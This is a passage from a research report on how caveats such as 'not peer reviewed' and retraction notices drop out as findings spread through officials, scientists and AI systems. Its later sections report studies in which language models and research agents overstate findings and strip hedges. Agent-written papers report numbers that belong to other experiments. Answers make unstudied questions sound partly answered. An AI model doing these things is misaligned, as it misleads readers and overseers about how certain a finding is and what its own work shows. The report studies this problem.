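The panels became more cautious as the certainty of the evidence fell from high to low, as GRADE intends, but with very-low-certainty evidence they were almost as firm as with high-certainty evidence. This may be because the weakest evidence often concerns emergencies, in which trials are difficult and doing nothing is dangerous. In five guidelines, every strong recommendation had weak evidence or none, and three of those guidelines dealt with emergencies, such as life-threatening bleeding during surgery.

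GRADE allows for such exceptions. For example, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient is likely to die without it, or strongly oppose one with doubtful benefit and certain harm. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* checked whether such mismatches were justified, and found that 91 of 104 were in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 were in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

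So a strong recommendation on weak evidence isn't necessarily misuse. But an evidence grade alone doesn't restrain a panel, and no one can tell justified exceptions from unjustified ones without examining the reasons. Officials who act on an unreviewed finding could also be asked to explain in writing why the evidence is enough for the decision.

### The MIT preprint on AI and materials discovery

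A more recent case involves a human-written paper about AI. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. It reported on 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly given them, in random order, an AI tool for finding new materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best researchers reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

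Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official uses of the preprint. The first was in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress dated 27 March 2025. It presented the results as fact, including that the company had fired 3% of its scientists, without mentioning that the study was a preprint. The study also shaped the briefing's main message. Two other studies had found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and this one seemed to show the opposite for scientists. The briefing concluded that much was still unknown about who would benefit, but that caveat concerned the subject rather than the study.

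Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave a speech, *The transformative power of AI*, at a conference in Frankfurt (Lagarde, 2025). She cited the preprint and two other papers as evidence that AI benefits high performers disproportionately, then said that inequality among workers was likely to grow. She did not mention the preprint's status either. The speech's footnotes identify several other sources as working papers, the usual form of unreviewed research in economics, but give only the author, title and date for the preprint.

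Nobody has published an account of how the two texts were written, so it is unclear whether the writers never saw the caveat or saw it and left it out. Those who wrote the congressional briefing may not have seen it, because the briefing links to a PDF on Toner-Rodgers's own website, where readers would have missed whatever arXiv displayed. But economists rely on working papers so routinely that a staff member might have known the paper's status and seen no reason to mention it.

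A stronger warning existed but was confidential. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had both praised the paper in public, took concerns about it to MIT, which began an internal review in early February, weeks before either official text appeared. On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had no confidence in the data or the research. MIT had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because Toner-Rodgers had not requested this as directed. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was influencing discussion "even in its non-published form".

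Peer review might not have caught the problem with Toner-Rodgers's paper, because economists were reading it and the clearest warning signs were in the materials science. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a blogger with a background in materials science, argues that the data were probably invented. For instance, few American companies employ as many people to discover materials as the paper described, and nearly every result was suspiciously clean. Yet Toner-Rodgers's website said that a leading economics journal had already invited a revision, and the blogger thinks the paper would have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention.

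The Congressional Research Service corrected its briefing on the day of MIT's announcement. It removed the study, rewrote the conclusion based on the two remaining studies, and added a note quoting the warning that nobody should rely on the findings. In July 2026, the ECB's website still had Lagarde's speech with the footnote and no correction.

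## What scientists did with preprint caveats

Scientists often drop preprint caveats too, mostly through ordinary citation habits, even though they know what a preprint is and can read the study behind a claim. They have also exposed some wrong findings within days of release, so it matters whether they did so because of the label or because of their own checking.

### How a claim loses its qualifiers

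In the mid-1970s the philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted the statements in scientific papers into five types. Type 1 is open speculation. Type 2 is a claim with a comment on how good the evidence is, type 3 is a claim attributed to a source, and type 4 is a claim asserted outright. Type 5 is a claim so familiar that nobody states it. A claim rises through the types as writers drop the qualifying words. For instance, "the structure was reported to be X" becomes "the structure is X".

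Here is how that could happen to an invented finding over three citations.

| Where the claim appears | Wording | Type | What has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preprint | "Our preliminary data suggest that compound A may slow tumour growth in mice." | 2 | |
| First citation | "Lee and colleagues reported that compound A slows tumour growth in mice." | 3 | "Preliminary", "may" |
| Second citation | "Compound A slows tumour growth." | 4 | The source, the mice |
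| Third citation | "We added compound A to the cultures as a growth inhibitor." | 5 | The claim itself, which the writer now takes for granted |

All three citing authors may be honest. The second may have read only the first citing paper and shortened its sentence a little.

Latour and Woolgar argued that scientists want colleagues to use their claims without comment, since a result has succeeded once that happens. They followed one of the laboratory's papers, which reported that a synthetic hormone had the same effect in rats as the natural one. Other papers cited it 62 times between 1974 and 1977. In 31 cases, the citing authors used the conclusion as a fact in their introductions. Four papers added new data that confirmed it, and one raised doubts.

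Dropping a qualifier is often justified. Once several laboratories have repeated an experiment, "may" is misleading, and a paper that restated every old doubt would be unreadable. Dropping it is a problem when no new evidence has come in. Scientists sometimes catch this. In Latour's notes, one researcher recalls a conference abstract that presented a hormone's production by tumour cells as "a well-known fact". A colleague asks what the evidence was, learns that the authors may never have tested for it directly, and suggests trying it the following Monday.

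### A weak claim that gained authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Harvard neurologist Steven Greenberg studied how papers cited the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

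Ten of the papers had experimental data on whether the protein was there. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. Six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the rest, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Later authors mostly ignored these results. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

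Greenberg named the ways in which authors had distorted the record.

| Distortion | What authors did | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored papers with conflicting data | The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental data |
| Amplification | Cited papers that had no data on the claim | 95% of all citation chains ran through four review articles from one research group |
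| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that had found no β amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the protein appears before other damage |
| Dead-end citation | Cited papers that did not address the point | Nine of the 37 citations about the timing of the damage |
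| Back-door invention | Cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had approved, and found biased or invented support for the claim in eight.

A notice about peer review could have prevented only the last distortion in the table, in which authors concealed that a source had not been fully peer-reviewed. Most of the other papers in the network came from journals. The biggest problem was that readers never saw the contrary evidence, and a label on the supportive papers would not have pointed them to it. When Greenberg simulated a network whose authors cited the critical papers as readily as the supportive ones, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

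Greenberg studied a single claim, and mapped what researchers believed without testing whether it was true. But other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited each other heavily but only twice cited an article that questioned the operation. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applied the method to two sets of figures, on food and water, in networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It looked for chains of citations that ended in a document that either gave no source for the claim or didn't contain it.

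### What scientists look for in a preprint

Most scientific papers cite a source in the text by a number or by name and date, so readers find its status only in the reference list. Four leading medical journals (the *BMJ*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*) let authors list preprints there, according to *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*. *The use and acceptability of preprints in health and social care settings* cites a survey in which about 75% of journals lacked clear policies on matters that included citing preprints. Nobody seems to have counted how often authors say in the sentence itself that a source is a preprint. Specialists who check the reference list will recognise "bioRxiv", but the caveat is lost when another author cites the citing paper.

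Scientists may also consider peer review less informative than other signs of quality. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked 3,759 researchers how much each of 19 pieces of information would help them judge a preprint. A majority rated eight as very or extremely important. One was conflicts of interest, and the other seven concerned openness, such as links to the data or to a plan written before the analysis, and independent verification, such as whether another group could reproduce the results. Most thought anonymous comments and simple endorsements mattered little. Researchers who disliked preprints cared more than others about whether the manuscript had been submitted to a journal.

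The preprint servers displayed little of what these researchers wanted. When Soderberg and colleagues checked eight servers in September 2019, even the best showed only seven of the 19 items, and the servers did especially poorly on the eight items that mattered most. However, the researchers were volunteers, mostly American and European, and about 70% of them favoured preprints. They were also describing their own judgement, and in practice some may look no further than the abstract and a famous name.

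### How much preprints change before publication

A scientist can reasonably pay little attention to the notice if preprints mostly hold up. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv with their journal versions. Four people read each pair of abstracts and graded the differences. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of the remaining changes softened, strengthened or slightly altered a conclusion. The journal version contradicted the preprint in only one of the 184 pairs.

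Randomised trials were at least as stable. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 119 trials posted in 2021 that later appeared in journals. Outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed between the two versions in 55% of them, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

If a biologist treated 100 ordinary preprints as journal articles, a main conclusion would later change substantially in about seven. Such changes matter little when the papers are background reading, and checking all 100 would take weeks. They matter much more when a whole project or a treatment depends on one paper. In early 2020, they also mattered more for preprints about the coronavirus.

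These figures make preprints look safer than they are, because they cover only papers that a journal accepted. Brierley and colleagues collected their sample so early that journals had published just 4% of the COVID-19 preprints. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* (Avissar-Whiting, 2022) reports that, among preprints online for more than two years, only 45% of those on Research Square had a link to a journal article, compared with 73% on bioRxiv and 74% on medRxiv. Some links were probably missing, but the preprints that no journal published are likely to include more of the bad ones.

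An unchanged conclusion can also be wrong, since referees rarely see raw data. Some changes had nothing to do with referees. Authors may have found the problem themselves or learned of it from a comment on the preprint. The comparison therefore shows how much a reader gains by waiting for the journal version, but it understates the full risk that a preprint is wrong.

### Retraction as a stronger label

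The label "not peer reviewed" leaves open whether a finding is right. A retraction is a much stronger label, because it means a journal has formally withdrawn the paper, usually over serious errors or misconduct. One would expect scientists to pass on this warning more than any other.

Scientists seldom acknowledge a retraction when they cite a retracted paper. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched the full text of about two million biomedical articles for sentences that cited retracted papers. They counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction, to give authors time to learn of it. Of the 13,252 sentences they found, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in the same parts of their articles as they had before the retraction.

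Citing works mention a retraction more often when the retracted paper is notorious. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a fraudulent paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38.2% of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction, and 71.7% of those from 2011 to 2018 noted the partial or full retraction. Many of the citing authors probably knew of the scandal before they read the paper, so publicity may have prompted more of these mentions than the retraction notices did.

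However, the 5.4% figure understates the effect of a retraction, because authors who notice one will often drop the citation, and Hsiao and Schneider could count only the citations that remained. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison group. That fell to 0.66 times in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times in the second.

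Together, the two studies suggest that retraction, the strongest label in science, stops most citations but adds a warning to very few of the rest. If the ratio had stayed at 1.3, the papers would have received nearly three times as many citations in the second year as they did. So about 64 of every 100 expected citations disappeared, and only about two of the remaining 36 mentioned the retraction. This rough estimate assumes that the retraction caused the whole fall and that both sets of papers behaved alike.

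Recent work suggests that many retracted papers are still cited long after retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. The citation database OpenAlex had records for 397, of which 212 were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one late citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so anyone who checked there could usually have seen the warning. But an author who copies a reference from an old paper or a saved PDF has no reason to check.

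A more visible mark may not help much either. Some journals add the word "retraction" to the paper's title. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* compared retracted papers with and without the word in their titles and found a median of one later citation in both groups. The study was observational, and journals may treat their worst cases differently, but the result fits the idea that many citing authors never go back to the paper's page.

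Other copies of a retracted paper may have no warning. In *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, only 98 of the 120 retracted papers sampled had a clear label on even one public version. Avissar-Whiting found 30 retracted journal articles that had begun as preprints on Research Square, bioRxiv or medRxiv. Only 11 of the preprints showed the retraction, even though these servers, unlike many others, automatically link to journal versions. In about six of ten cases, the reason for the retraction meant that the conclusions were no longer reliable. Readers of the 19 unmarked preprints would have seen, at most, the usual notice that the work had not been peer reviewed.

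A citation that doesn't mention the retraction isn't always misuse. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, which don't necessarily make the results wrong, and some authors cite a paper only for its method or as history. But errors also spread further than these counts suggest. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper that also examined 161 papers citing the papers that had cited it. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so even a reader who checked every reference would have found no warning.

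### The HIV preprint

Scientists are better at finding errors than at passing on warnings about them. On 31 January 2020 a group in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv about the new coronavirus. They had found that four short insertions in its spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, resembled pieces of HIV. They wrote that the resemblance was unlikely to be a coincidence, and some readers took the preprint as evidence that someone had engineered the virus.

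Biologists responded within hours, on Twitter and in the comments under the preprint. The resemblance to HIV meant very little, because the insertions were so short that a search of public databases found matches in many unrelated organisms. The group withdrew the preprint on 2 February and said they would revise it in response to the criticism.

Specialists contained the claim about as well as could be hoped, but the public was harder to reach. In April, Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of HIV, repeated the claim on French television. Viewers who trusted him as a Nobel laureate had little reason to look up the preprint's history.

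### The ivermectin meta-analyses

The Egyptian ivermectin preprint had a similar notice. Research Square withdrew it after about eight months in response to findings by the student Jack Lawrence, but by then experts had read it closely enough to extract its numbers for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one estimate.

Pooling results from several studies effectively removes the label from any one of them. Suppose four sound trials gave a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 50 people died in each group. A fifth, fabricated trial, reported in an unreviewed manuscript, has two deaths among 200 patients on the drug and 20 among 200 on the placebo. Adding up all five trials gives 52 deaths on the drug and 70 on the placebo, so the useless drug appears to cut deaths by 26%. Real meta-analyses weight the trials rather than just adding up deaths,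 but a false result distorts them in the same way. Someone quoting the 26% can't tell from the figure that it depends on the unreviewed manuscript.

The reviewers were not obviously careless. In *Correction*, a notice about their 2021 review of ivermectin, Cruciani and colleagues explained that they had assessed each trial with a standard checklist for bias and graded the overall evidence as low or very low in certainty. Such checklists rely on how the researchers say they ran the trial, so a fabricated trial can pass if its authors describe it well. The low grade still gave readers some protection, although the reviewers had missed the most serious reason for it.

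News of the withdrawal also spread slowly. Cruciani and colleagues submitted their review in August 2021, weeks after Research Square withdrew the preprint and *The Guardian* reported the problems. They said they had not known. Another journal published an expression of concern about a different ivermectin meta-analysis, whose authors then retracted it and planned a new version without the trial.

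The faulty Egyptian trial did not affect every meta-analysis equally. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* pooled three studies of whether the drug prevented confirmed infections, and found no significant effect with or without the Egyptian data. But reviewers could learn this only by rerunning the analysis. Lawrence and colleagues later argued that the affair showed the danger of basing meta-analyses on published summaries, according to *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*. Reviewers with access to each patient's record could have checked for duplicates and impossible dates themselves.

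### The label or the scrutiny

The preprint notice was present in both cases but failed to protect scientists in one of them. The speed of correction depended far more on who looked at the work and what they could examine. *The Lancet*'s Surgisphere study is a useful comparison because it had passed peer review.

| Finding | Status when released | What exposed the problem | Time until withdrawal or retraction |
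|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-like insertions in the coronavirus | Not peer reviewed | Searches of public sequence databases | 2 days |
| Surgisphere study of hydroxychloroquine | Peer reviewed | Outside researchers' questions about data that nobody could verify | 13 days |
| Egyptian ivermectin trial | Not peer reviewed | A student's examination of the text and patient data | About 8 months |

Three cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that scientists can find a fault quickly despite a reassuring label, and that they don't necessarily look for one because of a cautionary label. The first two findings were famous within a day or so. The HIV claim was also unusually easy to test, because the virus's sequence was public and a search took minutes.

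The notice may still have helped indirectly. Authors can probably withdraw a draft with less embarrassment than a published article, and a preprint server gives critics a place to post public objections. Avissar-Whiting found that journals took an average of 278 days to retract the 30 articles that had begun as preprints, compared with 678 days for all retracted papers published after 2014. Early exposure may have revealed problems sooner. But the sample is small, and most preprints were too recent for slow retractions to have happened yet.

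An alarming claim about a pandemic virus attracts hundreds of expert readers, but an ordinary preprint may have none before someone cites it. Only 28 of the 184 preprints that Brierley and colleagues studied had received a comment on the server, and *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* notes that earlier studies also found little feedback. More papers would leave the same experts less time for each, and the label "not peer reviewed" doesn't help them choose which to read, because every preprint has it.

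A more specific label could help scientists choose which preprints to rely on. The researchers surveyed by Soderberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the data were open and whether anyone independent had verified the claims. The ivermectin trial failed on both points. A label stating that nobody outside the team had examined the patient records might have prompted the reviewers to ask for them before pooling the results, though the label itself would not have exposed the fraud.

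## What AI systems do with caveats when they summarise research

Many people now first learn of a scientific finding from a chatbot's answer or from a report by a research agent, an AI system that searches for sources and writes up the results. Such a system may drop a caveat to save space, as a reporter might, or it may never receive the caveat. However, its developers can make it state a paper's status in every answer, whereas most newsrooms never got their reporters to do so in every story.

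### Where a label can drop out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a drug, and the best evidence is a preprint on medRxiv. The banner warning that the preprint has not been peer reviewed is part of the web page, so a program that extracts only the article's text will probably leave it out. The text itself may not mention peer review.

A search tool may pass on only the snippets that match the question, and a snippet from the results section won't include a notice from the first page. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) checked how much two systems read of the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. It opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Each system wrote about two-thirds of its reports without opening any of the pages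 it cited.

Some tools can read only a paper's abstract because the full text is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, where authors tend to put their doubts. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher.

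*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries lost much of the speakers' conversational hesitation. When the AI system also retrieved outside documents, formal expressions of uncertainty did not change significantly. A formal notice such as "not peer reviewed" might therefore survive summarising better than a researcher's offhand "we're not really sure", though the study did not test such notices.

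Finally, the user may paste the answer into an email or a report without its links, so people who read it there can't click through to the preprint.

To fix a missing label, a developer needs to know which step removed it, because telling a model to keep all caveats won't preserve a banner that the extraction program had already removed.

### Stronger claims than the papers made

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if it turned a result about the people studied into a general statement, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one paper reported that a procedure "was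 safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, but DeepSeek's summary called it a safe and effective treatment option.

The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts', which did not differ reliably from the articles. Among the AI systems, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude models produced summaries that were not significantly broader than the original abstracts.

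This test was strict, since a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counted against a summary even if plenty of other evidence supported the general claim. Specialists wrote the human summaries for other specialists, so the study doesn't show that AI systems do worse than ordinary reporters.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and used another model to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. They compared its judgements with those of 129 people. The people often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgements matched their average better than a typical individual's did.

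| Model | Rewrites that changed the certainty | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so overstatement isn't inevitable. But readers couldn't rely on the tone of its rewrites to judge how sure the scientists were. By the same measure, news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. Belem and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough, because the reporters had different aims and information.

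Belem and colleagues tested smaller models on whole abstracts, and these models strengthened claims between three and eleven times as often as they weakened them. Working from a whole abstract is closer to what a chatbot does with a paper, but the researchers had not checked this version of their measure against human judgement.

Research agents can also overstate findings when they combine many sources. Singha Roy and colleagues asked seven systems for research reports, then used AI tools to collect the evidence for and against each main conclusion from the documents the report cited. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions that went materially beyond the evidence ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 52%. The exact rates are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of these verdicts.

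In one report, an agent wrote that three techniques together "ensure" that a very large model stays fast. Each had saved computing time in some setting, but none of the sources had tested all three at once. Labels on the papers would not have helped much, because the conclusion came from the agent and had no label of its own.

Nobody knows exactly why models do this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests they may treat sweeping scientific statements as more credible than people do. But Belem and colleagues measured how strongly models believed each finding, and this did not predict whether a rewrite would sound more certain. Models may instead have learned the confident style of science journalism, or developers may have trained them on the ratings of people who prefer confident answers. Both explanations are plausible but untested for this kind of rewriting.

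Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising research, but in both 2026 studies the GPT models overstated findings less often. They also recommended lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, because this made broad conclusions much rarer. Belem and colleagues, however, found more changes in certainty at the lowest temperature. The two teams measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but users don't have a reliable temperature setting to choose.

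### Summaries of summaries

One AI system's output often becomes another's input, so a caveat reaches the final reader only if every system keeps it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that texts drifted steadily from the original when models rephrased them repeatedly, and fastest when several different models took turns.

Belem and colleagues later looked at caveats in particular, having models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. With sentences from radiology reports, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences had about three times as many words expressing doubt per hundred words, so there were more for the models to remove.

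Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word invented news article about a city's libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, repeating this for 100 steps in each of 100 chains. The city's name survived in every chain, but hedges had a half-life of one step, meaning half were gone after one retelling. Asking for a version for a human reader at the end restored almost nothing. The half-life is a rough figure because the article had only two hedges, one of them a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase".

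Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions' confidence scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all of them were near 4.4. The most confident texts moved further than the most tentative ones, so repeated AI retelling can tone down hype as well as remove doubt.

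Even this moderation is a problem for a status label, though, because a small, badly designed study and a large randomised trial would come out sounding about equally certain, and readers couldn't tell which deserved more trust. In follow-up experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### Retracted papers

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI answers identify a source as a preprint. The best evidence on status labels comes from retracted papers, which human authors also handle badly.

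In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and two co-authors chose 217 high-profile studies that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 gave the study a relatively high score. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that ChatGPT had also "reported some retracted facts as true" (*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*).

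ChatGPT had been asked about quality, so it might have left out retractions that it could have identified if asked. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models that run offline whether papers had been retracted. The models were given the titles and abstracts of 161 famous retracted papers, and in 82% to 88% of cases they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. Even when they answered correctly, the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

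The models often explained that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, so they seem to have looked for a label rather than relying on their training. Thelwall had also tested the models on about 34,000 ordinary papers, three of which turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When given the full text, the models identified these three as retracted in eight of nine attempts. Three papers are a very small sample, and the models were asked directly about retraction, but the difference suggests that a label in the text works much better than one the model has to remember. False alarms occurred in about one in 900 answers.

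A chatbot with web access can look up a paper's current status, which these offline models could not do. This only helps if the chatbot checks, and the agents that Singha Roy and colleagues studied rarely opened even the pages they cited.

### Papers by research agents

AI systems also reuse machine-made results when they write papers about their own experiments. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that one system produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They warn that an early error can grow in later stages if a system doesn't preserve the evidence and provenance behind its claims.

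Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured one such error, numbers that don't match the experiment they describe. They used a public test in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers and submitted all their working files. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of those 21, and six of the nine agents produced none.

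Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings, not results. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right place in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were not in the files at all. One paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

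By that count, a quarter of the numbers lacked support. The rate in the papers as a whole could be higher, because the sample contained extra numbers that an automatic checker had already approved. After adjusting for this, the estimated rates were about 23% in one part of the sample and 31% in the other. Around four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place.

This makes the errors hard to catch. Searching the files for a number seems like an obvious test, but it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also tests whether the number belongs to the claimed result:

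1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words attached to the entry (E). The score is the number of words they share, divided by √(|C ∪ E| × |C|), where |C| is the number of words in C and |C ∪ E| the number in either set.
3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
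4. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the false values scores as high.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, and the checker certified it. In another paper, an error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were fine. Readers who rejected a number because it was labelled "not verified" would be wrong more often than right. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. In the part of the sample not used to tune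 the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both approved were correct.

The results come from a single test in computational and physical science, and both people who checked the numbers were on the research team. The checker tests only whether the paper reports its numbers correctly, not whether the experiment was any good. Even so, a certificate for a particular number is a more useful status label than a general notice that an AI system wrote the paper.

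### Making software state the status

A developer can require a system to look up a source's status and display it every time. Researchers have tested several ways to make AI answers reflect the evidence more accurately, with very different results.

| What researchers changed | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o not to introduce inaccuracies | Summaries with a broad conclusion | 65% | 80% |
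| Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve meaning and certainty and not to add anything | News rewrites that changed the certainty | 64% | 42% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to match its claims to the evidence | Conclusions materially beyond the evidence | 61% | 44% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues did the same and supplied the full documents | Conclusions materially beyond the evidence | 61% | 25% |
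| Zyskind had a program assemble GPT-6 Astra's answer from separate checks | Answers that plainly stated that a question was unstudied | 8% | 95% |

Instructions alone are unreliable. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models they tested. The instructions Belem and colleagues used made models weaken claims about as often as they strengthened them, but four in ten rewrites still misrepresented the certainty. Singha Roy and colleagues got their best results when the system had both the instruction and the full text, as one would expect if many caveats are missing from what it otherwise reads. For GPT Luna 5.6, the combination reduced overstated conclusions from 29% to 12%.

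The last row is the closest test of a label that software adds every time. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that 98% of them were unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8% of the time and otherwise made the questions sound partly answered. For all six leading systems, the gap between recognising that questions were unstudied and reporting it was at least 30 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge better but also had larger gaps, so better models may not solve the problem on their own.

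Zyskind used a program to build the answer instead of relying on the model's prose. The program asked the model for its verdict, had it check the cited papers separately, and put the results into a fixed format. Reporting improved in all six systems. Whether a question has been studied is a different matter from whether a paper has been reviewed, but review status should be easier to report because a program can look it up without asking a model to judge. This works only if the status is in a form software can read.

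A fixed form would also be easier to introduce than a new habit among thousands of reporters, since one company can change every answer its chatbot gives. But if the chatbot reads an outdated record, it will give every user the wrong status, with no sceptical editor to notice. Nobody has tested whether users keep the status line when they copy an answer. If they copy only the sentence with the finding, the next reader won't see the status.

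## AI-generated findings released with caveats, 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns research by people. Since 2025, AI companies have also announced results from their own systems, mainly in mathematics. The largest announcement came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had made several smaller announcements before that, some more careful than others.

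### OpenAI's earlier announcements

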